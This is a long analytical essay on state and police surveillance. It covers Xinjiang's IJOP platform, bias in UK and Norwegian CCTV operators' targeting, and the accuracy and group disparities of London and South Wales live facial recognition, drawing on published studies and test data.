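A forester in 1800 had to ignore most of the forest because he could not process so much information. Fourcade and Gordon (2020), in *Learning Like a State*, argue that computers have removed this limit. They describe Scott's planners as ambitious but short of information, so they relied on broad categories that suppressed local differences. With machine learning, in which software works out rules from data, officials can collect the traces people leave and let the categories emerge from patterns in them. Fourcade and Gordon call a government that does this a "dataist state".

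Fourcade and Gordon's clearest example is a plan by Sidewalk Labs, a Google affiliate, for part of Toronto's waterfront. Sensors would have fed data to software that turned a street over to bicycles, pedestrians or priority vehicles as needed. Fourcade and Gordon think that Scott's criticism of planning like Brasília's, which assigned each activity its own zone before anyone moved in, would not have applied in Toronto. The plan is defunct, so it shows what its designers hoped for but not how residents would have fared.

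Raghavan and Schneier see more continuity. In *Seeing Like a Data Structure* (2024), an essay on the website Schneier on Security, they argue that programmers use the same simplifications as Scott's officials, only faster and in far more places. But people no longer need to make the simplifications or read them. One program can build a picture of the world and another can act on it, while the person nominally in charge understands neither. Farrell and Fourcade, in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, likewise describe machine learning as a way of classifying people, though very differently from a bureaucracy.

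Raghavan and Schneier also show that people can remake the world to fit a record without any government forcing them. Some restaurants have called themselves "Thai Food Near Me" to attract customers who type those words into a map, whereas Clavería needed teachers and priests to enforce his surnames. Raghavan and Schneier go too far when they predict that the whole approach will fail because the thinking behind it is wrong. A simplified model can work well for a narrow purpose, as it did for the first crop of spruce.

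Part of Scott's argument does not apply to machine classification. Officials no longer have to standardise people before classifying them, and a classifier with thousands of details about a neighbourhood need not fail by generalising crudely. It can still fail because those details come from the parts of life that leave records. Fourcade and Gordon discuss an Italian tax tool that compares people's recorded spending with their declared income. It may catch a shopkeeper who hides cash takings, but it would miss a billionaire with offshore trusts, who never needs to spend more than he declares.

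Scott's point about practical knowledge still holds, but more narrowly. A meter records that a household used more electricity this month, but a neighbour may know that a baby has arrived or that somebody is repairing the roof. More data can narrow the possible explanations, but somebody still has to decide which ones count as innocent, and the people in the records seldom have a say. Fourcade and Gordon accept that the planning state and the dataist state are equally top-down in this respect.

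### The police platform in Xinjiang

The Chinese police use a data system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) in Xinjiang, a north-western region where 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live. The authorities began a campaign of mass detention there in late 2016, and by 2019 credible estimates were that up to a million people were in "political education" camps. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) reconstructs the platform from the phone app that officials used with it. The organisation obtained a copy of the app and had Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineer it. The investigators recovered many of the menus and instructions that officials saw. They had no password and did not connect to the platform's servers, so they could not determine how the central system worked or how many people it flagged.

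Officials used the app to enter details such as a person's blood type, height and the colour of their car. The central system also received data from checkpoints, cameras, petrol stations and electricity meters. When it found something irregular, it sent an official an "investigative mission", usually with a list of possible explanations to choose from.

| What the platform flagged | What the official had to find out |
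|---|---|
| Unusual electricity use | Whether the household had new appliances, was renovating, farmed, owned suspicious tools or had no explanation |
| A driver buying petrol for someone else's car | Why the driver and the registered owner differed |
| An identity card that had gone "off-grid" | Whether the holder was at work elsewhere, at school, in hospital, abroad or in detention, among other reasons |
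| A stay abroad "for too long" | Where the person had gone and why, and whom they knew there |
| A relative's new phone number | Why the relative had obtained it |

The official then recorded whether the person seemed suspicious and needed further investigation by the police.

The app's code also contained a list of 36 "person types" for special attention. Human Rights Watch translates the full list, which includes unofficial imams, people who had made the pilgrimage to Mecca without state permission and people who had collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm". It also includes people who had more children than the law allowed, people who had stopped using a smartphone, and people who seldom used their front door and did not socialise with neighbours. Some entries create a feedback loop, since having been through political education was itself a reason for attention, as was being a relative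 of certain former prisoners.

When the system picked someone out at a checkpoint, the instructions were to collect information, hold the person for interrogation or arrest them immediately. Officials described the checkpoints and the platform as "filters" or "sieves". Those they considered most threatening went to prison or a camp, and others could not leave home, enter public places, travel outside their registered district or go abroad. This grading is a pure form of social sorting. Human Rights Watch suggests that it allowed the government to restore much of the Mao era's control over movement while leaving most workers free to travel to jobs.

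People who had left Xinjiang described what an alert could lead to. One man, called Alim in the report, had spent several weeks in police detention. A week after his release, an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall, and police took him to the station. They told him the list changed every day and he should stay away from public places. Another man travelled home from abroad with WhatsApp on his phone, one of 51 internet tools the app listed as suspicious. His wife sent him a receipt to prove that the phone was new and had come with WhatsApp, but the authorities took him to a camp. These accounts are good evidence of what followed an alert or a phone check, but they can't show which rule in the central system set off an alarm, because the people it stopped had no way to find out.

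Most of the flagged behaviour had nothing to do with religion or ethnicity. Human Rights Watch concludes that the platform collected data on everyone in the region, and says that biometric collection covered all residents aged 12 to 65. But Fourcade and Gordon quote a 2019 *New York Times* report that officials collected such data from minorities while generally ignoring Han Chinese, who are the majority in China but were 36 per cent of Xinjiang's population. Without figures for each group, outsiders cannot measure how much of the inequality came from the collection, the rules or the officials who applied them.

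One case suggests that officials' behaviour at checkpoints mattered. ChinaFile's *'Because There Were Cameras, I Didn't Ask Any Questions'* (2020) describes how Vera Zhou, a University of Washington student, set off an alarm when she scanned her identity card at a mall in Xinjiang in 2019. Outside her own police precinct, she usually tried to get past checkpoints by acting like a wealthy Han student who had forgotten her card. This makes sense only if guards were likely to excuse someone who looked Han. That would be categorical suspicion in the strict sense, applied by the guards even though the machine's rules were neutral.

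### How well the four conditions fit

The platform is a weaker test of machine learning than its reputation implies. Human Rights Watch found that much of it seemed to run on simple conditional rules, such as an instruction to investigate if the driver is not the registered owner. It is unclear whether the central system did anything more sophisticated. People had written most of the visible categories in advance, as in Scott's account. Yet officials also used local detail on a scale that no 19th-century state could have managed, and this made people easier to suspect. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials and other state employees to visit people's homes regularly. Only a neighbour would once have known a detail such as which door a family uses.

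Three of Scott's four conditions plainly hold. The state is authoritarian, and no independent courts, free press or civil organisations can restrain it. It also imposes administrative ordering through rules that assume one user per phone, one driver per car and one registered home per person. Lending a car to a cousin could prompt a visit from an official, so a prudent owner would stop lending it, and the register would become more accurate.

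High modernism is harder to establish, because Scott's high modernists believed they were improving human life, and we can't tell from an app's menus what leaders believed. Chen Quanguo, then Xinjiang's Communist Party secretary, demanded surveillance with "no blind spots, no gaps, no blanks unfilled" in 2017, and the state-owned contractor had promised to predict terrorism. Both sound like faith in a technical solution. The camps may reflect an ambition to remake people, but the checkpoints could equally come from fear of rebellion, which Scott counts among the oldest reasons for wanting a legible population.

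Cure53 examined a version of the app from November 2017, and later evidence covers purchases more than rules. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020) analysed some 76,000 procurement notices and related documents from across China and found that coordination between systems was "partial at best" and their effectiveness uncertain. The app itself contains a sign of this partial coordination, since an official looking into a missing identity card could report that its holder was in criminal detention or political education, which the state should already have known.

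Officials have since continued to buy surveillance systems. Kondi (2026), in *Monitoring the Frontier*, uses government and company records to argue that the same surveillance architecture now operates in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. Tatlow and Feng (2026), in *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"*, report that the study draws on more than 300,000 procurement records. Such records are strong evidence of what the state wanted and paid for, but they don't show which kinds of behaviour now lead to a police visit.

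Scott wrote to explain why ambitious schemes fail, and the platform looks like a poor way to find terrorists. Human Rights Watch found that many of the behaviours it flagged, and perhaps most, had no clear connection with terrorism. One official complained that colleagues had done the work it required until their eyes were red. But after a second alarm at a checkpoint, Alim stayed at home for weeks and stopped going to internet cafes with his friend. Crude rules were enough if the aim was to confine and frighten people like him.

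The difference is in who a mistake harms. Foresters needed the spruce to grow and Soviet planners needed peasants to produce grain, so a bad simplification eventually hurt the people who had imposed it. A police force that detains an innocent man may lose nothing, particularly when officials write that people "who ought to be taken, should be taken". Scott's theory therefore applies better to schemes that depend on the cooperation of the people they simplify than to systems for excluding them. Each dot on the Amsterdam map stood for ten people, and the map was still accurate enough to guide the round-ups.

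## What observers saw in camera control rooms

Between May 1995 and April 1996, Norris and his colleague Gary Armstrong studied three control rooms in England where operators watched street cameras. They shadowed 25 operators for a total of 592 hours to learn whom the operators picked out from a crowd of strangers.

The researchers gave the places invented names. Metro City was the commercial centre of a city of more than 500,000 people, with 32 cameras and a control room inside the police station. County Town was an affluent market town where the main screens showed pictures from about 25 cameras. Inner City was a run-down high street in a poor and ethnically diverse borough, with 16 cameras. Control room work was badly paid. Statewatch's *UK*, a review of the researchers' 1999 book, reports pay of between £2.60 and £4.60 an hour for a week of 42 to 60 hours.

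### Whom the operators followed

The researchers counted a surveillance as "targeted" if an operator kept a camera on a person or group for more than a minute, or if someone outside the control room, such as a police officer or store detective, had asked for it. They recorded 888 targeted surveillances, and in 711 of them they could note the age, race, sex and appearance of the main person watched. Of these people, 93 per cent were male, 39 per cent were teenagers and 31 per cent were Black.

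These shares could simply reflect who was misbehaving, so the researchers coded the reason for each surveillance. They called it "crime related" if the operator had any explicit ground for suspicion, even a mistaken one. This category included a youth crouching beside a car, probably to tie his shoelace, whom the operator suspected of theft. It also included a known shoplifter. Surveillance of rowdy drinkers at closing time was "order related". If neither the person's behaviour nor a known record explained the operator's interest, the researchers wrote down "no obvious reason". This was the largest category, with 36 per cent of all surveillances, and *CCTV and the Social Structuring of Surveillance* shows that it was unevenly distributed.

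| Group | Share of the group's surveillances with no obvious reason |
|---|---|
| Black people | 68% |
| White people | 35% |
| Teenagers | 65% |
| People over 30 | 21% |
| Men | 47% |
| Women | 16% |

By a rough calculation from these percentages, Black people made up less than a fifth of the people operators followed for a visible reason and nearly half of those they followed without one. This calculation treats everyone who was not Black as white.

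The coding favors the operators, because any visible pretext counts as a reason for watching someone. An experienced operator might react to something the observer misses, but that would have to happen far more often with Black targets than with white ones to produce a gap of this size.

Operators also watched some groups for longer. In *Surveillance, Order and Social Control*, his report to the study's funder, Norris (1997) reported that three in ten surveillances of Black people lasted nine minutes or more, compared with one in nine surveillances of white people.

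### The rules they worked by

Operators had to choose somehow, and nobody had taught them how. Norris and Armstrong, in *The suspicious eye*, describe the working rules that they developed instead. In substance these were:

- Young men, and young Black men above all, are the likeliest offenders.
- Running, loitering and rowdiness mean trouble.
- A person with a known criminal record is worth following.
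- Some people are in the wrong place for the time of day, such as a young man in a car park at three in the morning.
- Drunks, beggars, homeless people and street traders don't belong in a shopping street.
- People who look lost, or who suddenly turn back, are up to something.
- Anyone who hides from the cameras or makes gestures at them has something to hide.

Operators mostly judged people by clothes and posture. They seldom knew anyone's record, and although running and loitering may seem like sensible grounds for suspicion, they rarely led operators to a crime. Operators found a hood suspicious even on a bitterly cold night, partly because it might keep the camera from getting a clear picture of the face. Operators at all three sites also believed that petty criminals had a distinctive walk, but their descriptions of it conflicted, ranging from a straight back with the head up to a shuffle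 with the chin down.

One field note shows how the rules worked together. One morning an operator noticed two smartly dressed men in their early twenties looking into a bag in a shopping precinct. One of them was Black, which was unusual in that city centre. One handed the other a piece of paper, and they parted with a high-five. The two operators on duty thought the slap was too soft and that one man's hand was cupped, so it might have been a drug deal. They followed the Black man, who had the bag, on camera to a menswear shop and watched the door, expecting him to run out with stolen clothes. After a few minutes they zoomed in through the window and saw that he worked there as a sales assistant.

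A minority of the operators used racist words, and their colleagues and managers tolerated this. Personal prejudice doesn't fully explain the targeting, since Black operators also singled out young Black people, though usually with less hostility. In Inner City, the targeting was policy. The police officer who set up the scheme told both shifts to prioritise Black youths, drug dealing and street robbery. Operators therefore concentrated on one junction, where Black pupils changed buses after school, and hardly monitored most of the other cameras.

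In Metro City, policy also spared older and better-off offenders. The police liaison officer said operators were not to use the cameras against traffic offences or unpaid vehicle tax, because this would spoil the "feel-good" effect on shoppers. People over 30 were about half the population but only 15 per cent of those targeted.

Women made up only 7 per cent of the main targets, or about 50 people. In two-thirds of those cases, a store detective had reported a known shoplifter or the woman was openly disorderly. In nearly 600 hours of observation, operators followed one woman to protect her, as she walked to and from a cash machine, and about five out of sexual interest. One night an operator and several police officers watched a couple quarrel in the street for 25 minutes, booing and cheering, and nobody went to help when the man hit the woman. Police did respond and make arrests when men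 committed lesser assaults on other men outside nightclubs. A camera system can therefore also fail a group by ignoring it.

### Did the suspicion pay off?

The operators may have been right about whom to follow. The outcome test checks this by comparing how often scrutiny finds wrongdoing in different groups. If operators need less evidence to follow a Black person than a white one, a larger share of the Black people they follow than of the white people should turn out to have done nothing wrong.

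In the raw figures, Black people were 32 per cent of the targets in this comparison but only 9 per cent of those arrested. An arrest was about a fifth as likely to follow when the target was Black (dividing each group's share of arrests by its share of targets gives 9 ÷ 32 = 0.28 for Black people and 91 ÷ 68 = 1.34 for everybody else). Similarly, teenagers were 39 per cent of targets but 18 per cent of those arrested, while people in their twenties were 46 per cent of targets and 82 per cent of those arrested.

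However, these percentages come from very few arrests. Nine, 18 and 82 per cent correspond to one, two and nine people out of eleven. Norris reports that the 888 surveillances led the police to send officers 45 times and make arrests in 12 incidents. Presumably the researchers lacked personal details for one of the twelve. According to Statewatch, the 1999 book confirms that only one arrest involved a Black person.

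If arrests had followed the mix of targets, there would still have been about a 9 per cent chance that no more than one of the eleven people arrested would be Black. If two of the other ten people arrested had been Black, the arrest rate for Black targets would have been about four-fifths of everyone else's instead of a fifth. The figures for sending officers are somewhat firmer. Black people were the target in about six (14 per cent) of the 45 cases in which officers were sent, while their share of surveillances would predict about 14. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a hundred times.

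But differences between the three sites may explain much of both gaps. Metro City had 32 of the 45 deployments and nine of the arrest incidents, and County Town had ten and three. Inner City had three deployments and no arrests. Its operators hesitated to call the police even with clear evidence on the screen, and when they did call, the police often failed to come. Inner City was also the diverse borough where operators had instructions to watch Black youths, so many of the Black targets were probably at the one site where surveillance never led to an arrest. Comparing Black and white targets within each site would address this, but it would split a dozen arrests into even smaller groups.

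An arrest is also a poor measure of wrongdoing. The tapes held enough evidence to justify an arrest in 21 of the incidents that officers attended, but officers settled many of these informally. Seven of the twelve incidents that led to arrests involved fighting, which is much easier to see on camera than a drug deal. If the police were more willing to arrest Black suspects, the arrest figures would make operators' suspicion of Black people look more justified than it was.

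A larger study would still face a problem that statisticians call infra-marginality. Bias concerns the threshold for suspicion, which is how likely wrongdoing has to look before an operator follows someone. Only the people just above that threshold reveal where it is, but an arrest rate averages over everyone above it.

Suppose an operator follows anyone who seems to have at least a 5 per cent chance of committing an offence, whatever their race. He follows 100 people in each of two groups. In the first, 90 people have exactly that chance, and the other ten are about to fight outside a nightclub and have a 55 per cent chance, so he will see about ten offences. In the second, all 100 have a 5 per cent chance, so he will see about five. The offence rate is twice as high in the first group, even though he applied the same threshold to both. Different thresholds can also produce equal rates.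 This can happen if an operator follows white people only at 10 per cent and Black people at 5 per cent, but a few of the Black people he follows are very likely to offend.

The late-night fights in Metro City could have raised the average in this way for the mostly white crowd that took part in them. The arrest figures are therefore weak evidence that operators needed less reason to follow Black people. The coded reasons are better evidence because they record the grounds for following people. Operators followed two-thirds of their Black targets for no visible reason, compared with one-third of their white targets.

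*CCTV and the Social Structuring of Surveillance* argues that crime statistics partly record whom the police have chosen to look for, which weakens the defence that operators were only following the statistics. It cites research in which racial differences in offending disappeared when juveniles reported their own offences. People may not report honestly. But an operator who relied on police records to decide whom to watch, and whose arrests then went into those records, would have no way of discovering that they were wrong.

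### Who was in the street

Judging whether operators watched a group too much requires comparing the group's share of surveillance with its share of a comparison population. Norris and Armstrong estimated that operators targeted Black people at 1.5 to 2.5 times the rate their share of the population would predict, with the highest figure in County Town.

The people operators watch should be compared with the people who use the area, rather than with a census of residents, because cameras record only those who come past. A town centre draws shoppers by day and drinkers by night, and teenagers spend more time in the street than their parents do. Statewatch says that the researchers used the estimated racial mix of people using each area, "erring on the side of caution". That is the right comparison, although an estimate is less reliable than a count.

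For the psychologist David Williams's paper *Effective CCTV and the Challenge of Constructing Legitimate Suspicion*, a researcher spent five weekdays in a control room in the south of England, coding the people operators followed between nine and five. The next week she recorded people on the same kinds of street until she had as many as the operators had followed.

| | Targets | People in the street |
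|---|---|---|
| Male | 74% | 45% |
| Aged 10 to 20 | 24% | 9% |
| Aged 21 to 30 | 45% | 26% |
| Scruffy | 49% | 14% |
| Black | 6% | 3% |

Operators clearly over-watched young, male and scruffy people, and most often gave "loitering" as their reason. The difference for ethnicity was not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that race made no difference, because the study had only 11 Black targets to compare with six Black passers-by. The ratio, a little under two, falls inside the range from the 1990s, though the sample was too small to confirm that range or rule it out.

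The count is imperfect because the researcher made it a week late and only in daytime. Dress also goes along with behaviour, so a scruffy man may attract a camera because he is standing still for an hour. Williams points out a deeper problem, which is that nobody knows how much crime the people the cameras didn't watch were committing. To find out, the police would have to stop a matched sample of smartly dressed older women and question them as they question young men.

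### When the guards do not care, and when they throw people out

A decade of further observation showed that control rooms differ a great deal, including in how much their operators watch. Norris and McCahill spent 120 hours in the control room of a south London shopping mall with 14 cameras. They counted 84 targeted surveillances, using a lower minimum length of 30 seconds, and the operators had started only 29 of them. One guard started 22 of these, although he sat at the desk only during the main operator's breaks. The main operator preferred reading the racing pages to watching the screens. When the police asked for help finding two missing boys, he passed the message to the guards but did not look for the boys on camera.

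Seven of the ten guards were Black, and several had quarrelled with the police, at work or outside it. They eventually took back the radio that let local officers listen to them. The study gives no ethnic breakdown of the people they followed, so we can't tell from it whether the racial pattern held there. It does show that a camera system's bias may come largely from one keen employee. The guards' idleness gave shoppers some protection, but not reliably. One guard, speaking of banned customers, said anyone "really scruffy" or drunk was liable to be thrown out.

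Scruffiness mattered even more in Oslo. In *Controlling CCTV in Public Spaces*, Sætnan, Lomell and Wiecek (2004) compared three neighbouring systems around one Oslo square with a department store's system in Copenhagen. They also used a 30-second minimum and recorded 242 targeted surveillances in 113 hours.

| | Department store | Shopping mall | Transport centre | Open street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
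| No obvious reason for watching | 4% | 48% | 34% | 23% |
| Target looked scruffy | 6% | 54% | 30% | 30% |
| Target from an ethnic minority | 32% | 22% | 22% | 20% |
| Surveillance led staff or police to respond | 18% | 69% | 46% | 22% |
| Responses known to end in ejection | 0% | 36% | 31% | 6% |
| Responses known to end in arrest | 8% | 2% | 6% | 35% |

Camera operators in Norway, like those in England, followed young men for no visible reason, but the stigma there attached mainly to the drug users and drinkers who gathered near the square. English operators seldom got anyone to act on what they saw. In the Oslo mall, guards went out after more than two-thirds of the surveillances and often escorted the person to the door, which is much worse for a homeless man than being followed by a camera.

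The organisations' different aims explain much of the variation. The mall's owners rented out shops and wanted a high-class image. They had given each shop an alarm button, and young clerks working alone tended to press it when somebody frightening walked in, so the guards removed such people before they reached a shop. The department store wanted to catch thieves without offending customers, so its detectives waited until they could prove a theft. When a guard once reported a shabby man at the entrance, the operator recognised him as a local alcoholic on his way to buy wine and stopped watching. The same technology served different aims, as one would expect from Graham and Wood's view of it, but four sites in two countries are too few to isolate the cause.

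The department store's operators almost never watched people for "no obvious reason", yet the store had the highest share of ethnic minority targets. One operator noticed this and was troubled by it. He wondered whether the guards at the door were responsible, and Sætnan and colleagues found that people the guards had reported were more often dark-skinned than people the operators had picked out. Suspected theft counts as a visible reason in the coding even if a guard's prejudice prompted the suspicion, so the "no obvious reason" measure misses bias that comes from guards' tip-offs. Only a count of the customers could show whether minorities were over-represented.

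### From the control room to the facial recognition van

With live facial recognition, operators no longer have to guess whom to suspect from caps and ways of walking, because they see only faces that resemble somebody on the watchlist. For the *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial*, Fussey and Murray (2019) observed how officers used the technology at the last six of ten trials that the Metropolitan Police ran between 2016 and 2019. They sat with the officers who reviewed the alerts and talked to those who made the stops.

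The software produced 42 alerts that the observers could analyse. Officers rejected 16 as not credible and tried to stop the person in the other 26 cases. Four people disappeared into the crowd. Officers reached the other 22, of whom the software had identified eight correctly and 14 incorrectly.

The trade journalist Tony Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, reported that the system was 81 per cent inaccurate and that the force had attacked the findings. The 81 per cent counts every alert without a verified match as a mistake, including 20 where nobody checked the person's identity, some of which may have been correct. The firmer finding is that when officers stopped someone, they had the wrong person in 14 of 22 cases, or 64 per cent. The police have since raised the threshold for a match, so neither figure describes the system they use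 now, though the way officers respond to its alerts may have changed less.

Officers judged the first seven alerts from the facial recognition software credible, sometimes at once, but six were wrong. They first overruled the software almost halfway through the third observed trial, in Soho in December 2018. They rejected 16 of the remaining 35 alerts, including two where the software had matched a face with someone of the other sex.

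Overruling the machine did not always lead to a better decision. During the second Soho trial, the system produced an alert with a score of 0.63, the highest of the day. One officer hurried out of the van while the others kept comparing the pictures. Because of the difference in age, they began to think this was probably someone else. By then their colleague had stopped the man and confirmed that he was wanted.

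Officers in South Wales accepted a much smaller share of the software's alerts than officers in London. *‘Assisted’ Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion*, by Fussey, Davies and Innes, compares the two forces, drawing on Davies and Innes's observations of the South Wales trials. At the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, officers judged 78 of 2,632 alerts credible, or 3 per cent. At the other South Wales events they accepted 80 of 268, or 30 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in London. Officers who receive thousands of bad alerts evidently learn to ignore most of them, while a single alert in a ten-hour day, as at the second Stratford trial in London, is hard to dismiss. The percentages don't measure deference to the software exactly, because a better match deserves more belief and the picture quality at the Cardiff final was poor.

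Gary Marx hoped that a machine could take the choice of suspect away from a biased officer. In the van, nobody picked out a passer-by because he was young or Black, so automation removed the kind of discretion that Norris and Armstrong had recorded. (The 42 alerts are too few to show whether the software itself treats racial groups alike.) But officers had made other choices before anyone walked past the camera, and Fussey and colleagues documented three of them.

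In camera trials in Stratford and near Leicester Square, the police scanned different people from those whose behaviour they had used to justify the trials. They justified the Stratford trials by the borough's rates of violence and robbery, but put the cameras at a shopping mall almost half a mile from the worst hotspot, partly because the equipment was easier to install there. They justified the trials near Leicester Square by the crime that accompanies the area's nightlife, but held them in daylight because the cameras worked badly in the dark.

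Officers also chose whom to look for. "Wanted" could mean wanted by a court or only wanted for questioning. In Soho, some officers tried to add local "characters" known for antisocial behaviour to the watchlist, and in South Wales one watchlist included people whom intelligence officers suspected of picking pockets at concerts. A few London officers wanted to list everyone wanted in the city, more than 23,700 people. Fussey and colleagues call this "bureaucratic suspicion", meaning suspicion that starts from police records and so returns to people the police already know. It is more precise than following anyone in a hood because each entry names an individual, but it also carries over any bias in the records, which the officer in the van can't see.

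The Metropolitan Police kept the threshold for a facial recognition match at the supplier's recommended 0.55 during the observed trials, while South Wales Police raised theirs to 0.59 to improve their results. When setting it, both forces considered how many officers they had available to stop people, so a passer-by's chance of a mistaken stop depended partly on staffing.

Officers also used discretion after an alert. At the Romford trials in early 2019, some officers had handheld devices that showed them the alerts, and they sometimes stopped a person whom the control room had already ruled out. Later research has paid more attention to what officers think of the technology. In *Policing faces*, Urquhart and Miranda (2021) found concern and scepticism among 26 frontline officers in Britain. Those views count against the idea that police officers trust whatever a computer tells them, but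 the officers at Stratford might have expressed the same doubts in an interview and still stopped all five people.

Camera operators in the 1990s treated anyone who hid from the cameras as a suspect, and police at Romford still did, stopping people who covered their faces or declined to walk past. One man protested after such a stop. Police said he became aggressive, and they fined him £90 for a public order offence. An officer had meanwhile photographed him with a handheld device and compared his face with the watchlist, but found no match. The first Romford trial ended early, at about half past four, because too many officers were busy arresting people who had refused to pass the cameras.

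## Controlled tests of facial recognition across groups

Fussey and Murray's 42 alerts did not show whether the software treats racial groups alike, and nobody could tell how many wanted people had walked past unnoticed. A controlled test avoids both problems. Testers recruit people whose identities they know, search for them in a database whose contents they know, and count the errors for each group at a fixed threshold.

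Testers run two kinds of search. In the first, the database contains a picture of the person, and the true positive identification rate, or hit rate, is the share of searches that find it. In the second, they leave the person's picture out, so any match must be wrong, and the false positive identification rate is the share of searches that return a match. Both rates depend on the settings, so a claim that a system is "98 per cent accurate" means little by itself.

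### Early tests

Introna and Wood (2004), in *Picturing Algorithmic Surveillance*, examined the evidence when suppliers were claiming that their software worked equally well on all races and both sexes. A large American test in 2002 had compared ten suppliers' systems on visa photographs of 37,437 people. The best system put the right person first in 73 per cent of searches with a false match rate of 1 per cent, but the best systems managed only 50 per cent on outdoor pictures. The leading systems recognised men more often than women and older people more often than younger ones. Almost everyone in the photographs was Mexican, so the testers couldn't compare races. A smaller study in 2003 compared them and found that one type of algorithm recognised Asian and African American faces more easily than white ones.

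Introna and Wood expected minorities to be worse off because the software recognised them better. Operators tired of false alarms would raise the threshold for a match, and the people who still set off alarms would tend to come from the groups the software recognised best. Operators would also take alarms more seriously once they were rare. At Fresno airport in California, a system that gave about one false alarm for every 750 passengers flagged a man who looked as if he might be from the Middle East, and the FBI held him overnight.

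The argument has a gap, because a high hit rate does not imply a high false positive rate. An unusual face may be easy to recognise and also hard to confuse with anyone else's. Introna and Wood had no false positive rates by race to test the argument.

The most famous test of bias, *Gender Shades* (2018), examined software that classifies faces as male or female. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' products and found error rates of up to 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women and no more than 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. Those errors are serious, but the study didn't measure how often software mistakes someone for a particular suspect.

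The US standards institute, NIST, tested facial recognition systems in 2019. Harwell (2019) reported that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified, and that African American women had more false matches in the kind of search police investigators use. NIST found that systems varied widely, and the factor of 100 comes from the worst cases. The size of the gap today therefore depends on which product a police force has bought and how it has set the match threshold.

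### The live system in London and South Wales

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested NeoFace, the software that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use. In July and August 2022, 401 actors, extras and police cadets mingled with the crowds at five live deployments in London and Cardiff. Each wore a numbered badge and was told to walk past the cameras ten times. The laboratory later replayed the video against a list of about 178,000 custody photographs that contained equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women.

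Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, reports a hit rate of 89 per cent at a threshold of 0.6, compared with about 72 per cent for an earlier version of the system. The false positive rate, scaled down to a watchlist of 10,000 faces, was about 1 in 6,000, and for a list of 1,000 it was 1 in 60,000. The earlier version wrongly flagged about 1 in 1,000 passers-by, with lists of 2,000 to 4,000 faces.

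Asian women had the highest hit rate and Black women the lowest, but the differences by sex and ethnicity were small enough to be due to chance. Age made a clearer difference. The software recognised 83 per cent of people under 20 and 93 per cent of those aged 42 and over, partly because all the under-18s came on the busiest day, when taller people often blocked the cameras' view of them.

The number of false matches depended heavily on the threshold. There were none at 0.64, but one participant had false matches at 0.62 and seven did at 0.60. More participants had them at 0.58 and 0.56, where significantly more Black participants than Asian or white ones were falsely matched. Mansfield recommended a threshold of at least 0.6 and judged the system equitable in that range.

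That judgement is weaker than it sounds because it rests on only seven people. If four of the seven had been Black, Black participants would have been about three and a half times as likely as the others to have a false match. Even that difference would not have counted as significant, because a result at least that lopsided would occur by chance about one time in ten. The 2023 analysis showed no difference that a test of this size could detect at a threshold of 0.6, but it showed a clear one just below that threshold. POST nevertheless describes the analysis as showing no difference in performance between population groups.

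However, those seven people had false matches against a list far longer than the ones police use on the street. With a list of ordinary length, the risk to any one passer-by at 0.6 was tiny in every group.

### Why a low error rate can still produce mostly wrong alerts

A false alert rate of 1 in 6,000 means that the system wrongly flags about one in every 6,000 people who pass the camera and are not on the list. An officer looking at an alert needs to know how likely it is to be wrong, which also depends on how many of the passers-by are on the list.

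Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera, and 100 of them are on a watchlist of 10,000. With a hit rate of 89 per cent, the software correctly flags 89 of them. It also wrongly flags about 17 of the other 99,900, so 16 per cent of its alerts are wrong. If only ten of the passers-by are on the list, software with the same accuracy correctly flags about nine and still wrongly flags about 17, so 65 per cent of its alerts are wrong.

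In general, if b is the share of passers-by who are on the list, h the hit rate and f the false positive rate, the share of alerts that are wrong is:

f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + hb]

At the older rates of 72 per cent and 1 in 1,000, the crowd with ten listed people would produce about seven correct alerts and 100 wrong ones. This helps explain why the officers Fussey and Murray observed stopped the wrong person so often.

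Shortening the watchlist doesn't necessarily reduce the share of alerts that are wrong. If the police cut it at random from 10,000 names to 1,000, false alerts fall by nine-tenths, but so does the number of listed people in the crowd, so the share stays the same. The share falls only if the police keep the people who are likely to turn up.

The Metropolitan Police now do much better than either example. POST reports that ten of the 2,077 alerts from their live system in 2024–25 were wrong. The force's threshold of 0.64 probably explains much of this, since nobody in Mansfield's test had a false match at that setting.

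If the two crowds above were two groups of equal size, an innocent person would have the same chance of a false alert in both, about 1 in 6,000. But 16 per cent of the alerts would be wrong in the first group and 65 per cent in the second, because the police have listed more people from the first. An outcome test on alerts would therefore find a disparity even though the software treated both groups identically.

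### The search tool for the Police National Database

The laboratory's test of the national search tool produced much larger gaps. Cognitec makes the tool, and police run around 25,000 searches a month with it, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports tests that searched a database of about 180,000 images using photographs of the same 401 people, including selfies and phone pictures. With no threshold, the right picture ranked first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches for people in the database, but the software also returns candidates for people who are not in it. The table converts the measured rates into errors per 10,000 searches.

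| Threshold | Person in the database, but missed | Person not in the database, but falsely matched |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 20 | 3,260 |
| 0.75 | 50 | 1,310 |
| 0.80 | 100 | 270 |
| 0.85 | 260 | 20 |
| 0.90 | 810 | 0 |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 is a good trade-off, since it prevents 2,990 false matches and loses 80 true ones. Raising it from 0.85 to 0.90 loses another 550 true matches to prevent the last 20 false ones. Whether that second increase is worthwhile depends on what police do with a false match and how badly they need to find the person.

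The errors also affect different groups at different settings. The laboratory compared false positives at a setting of 0.80, where there were enough of them to analyse, and misses at 0.90.

| Group | False positives at 0.80 | Missed at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 1.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 17.0% |
| White women | 0.1% | 7.9% |
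| White men | 0.0% | 9.5% |

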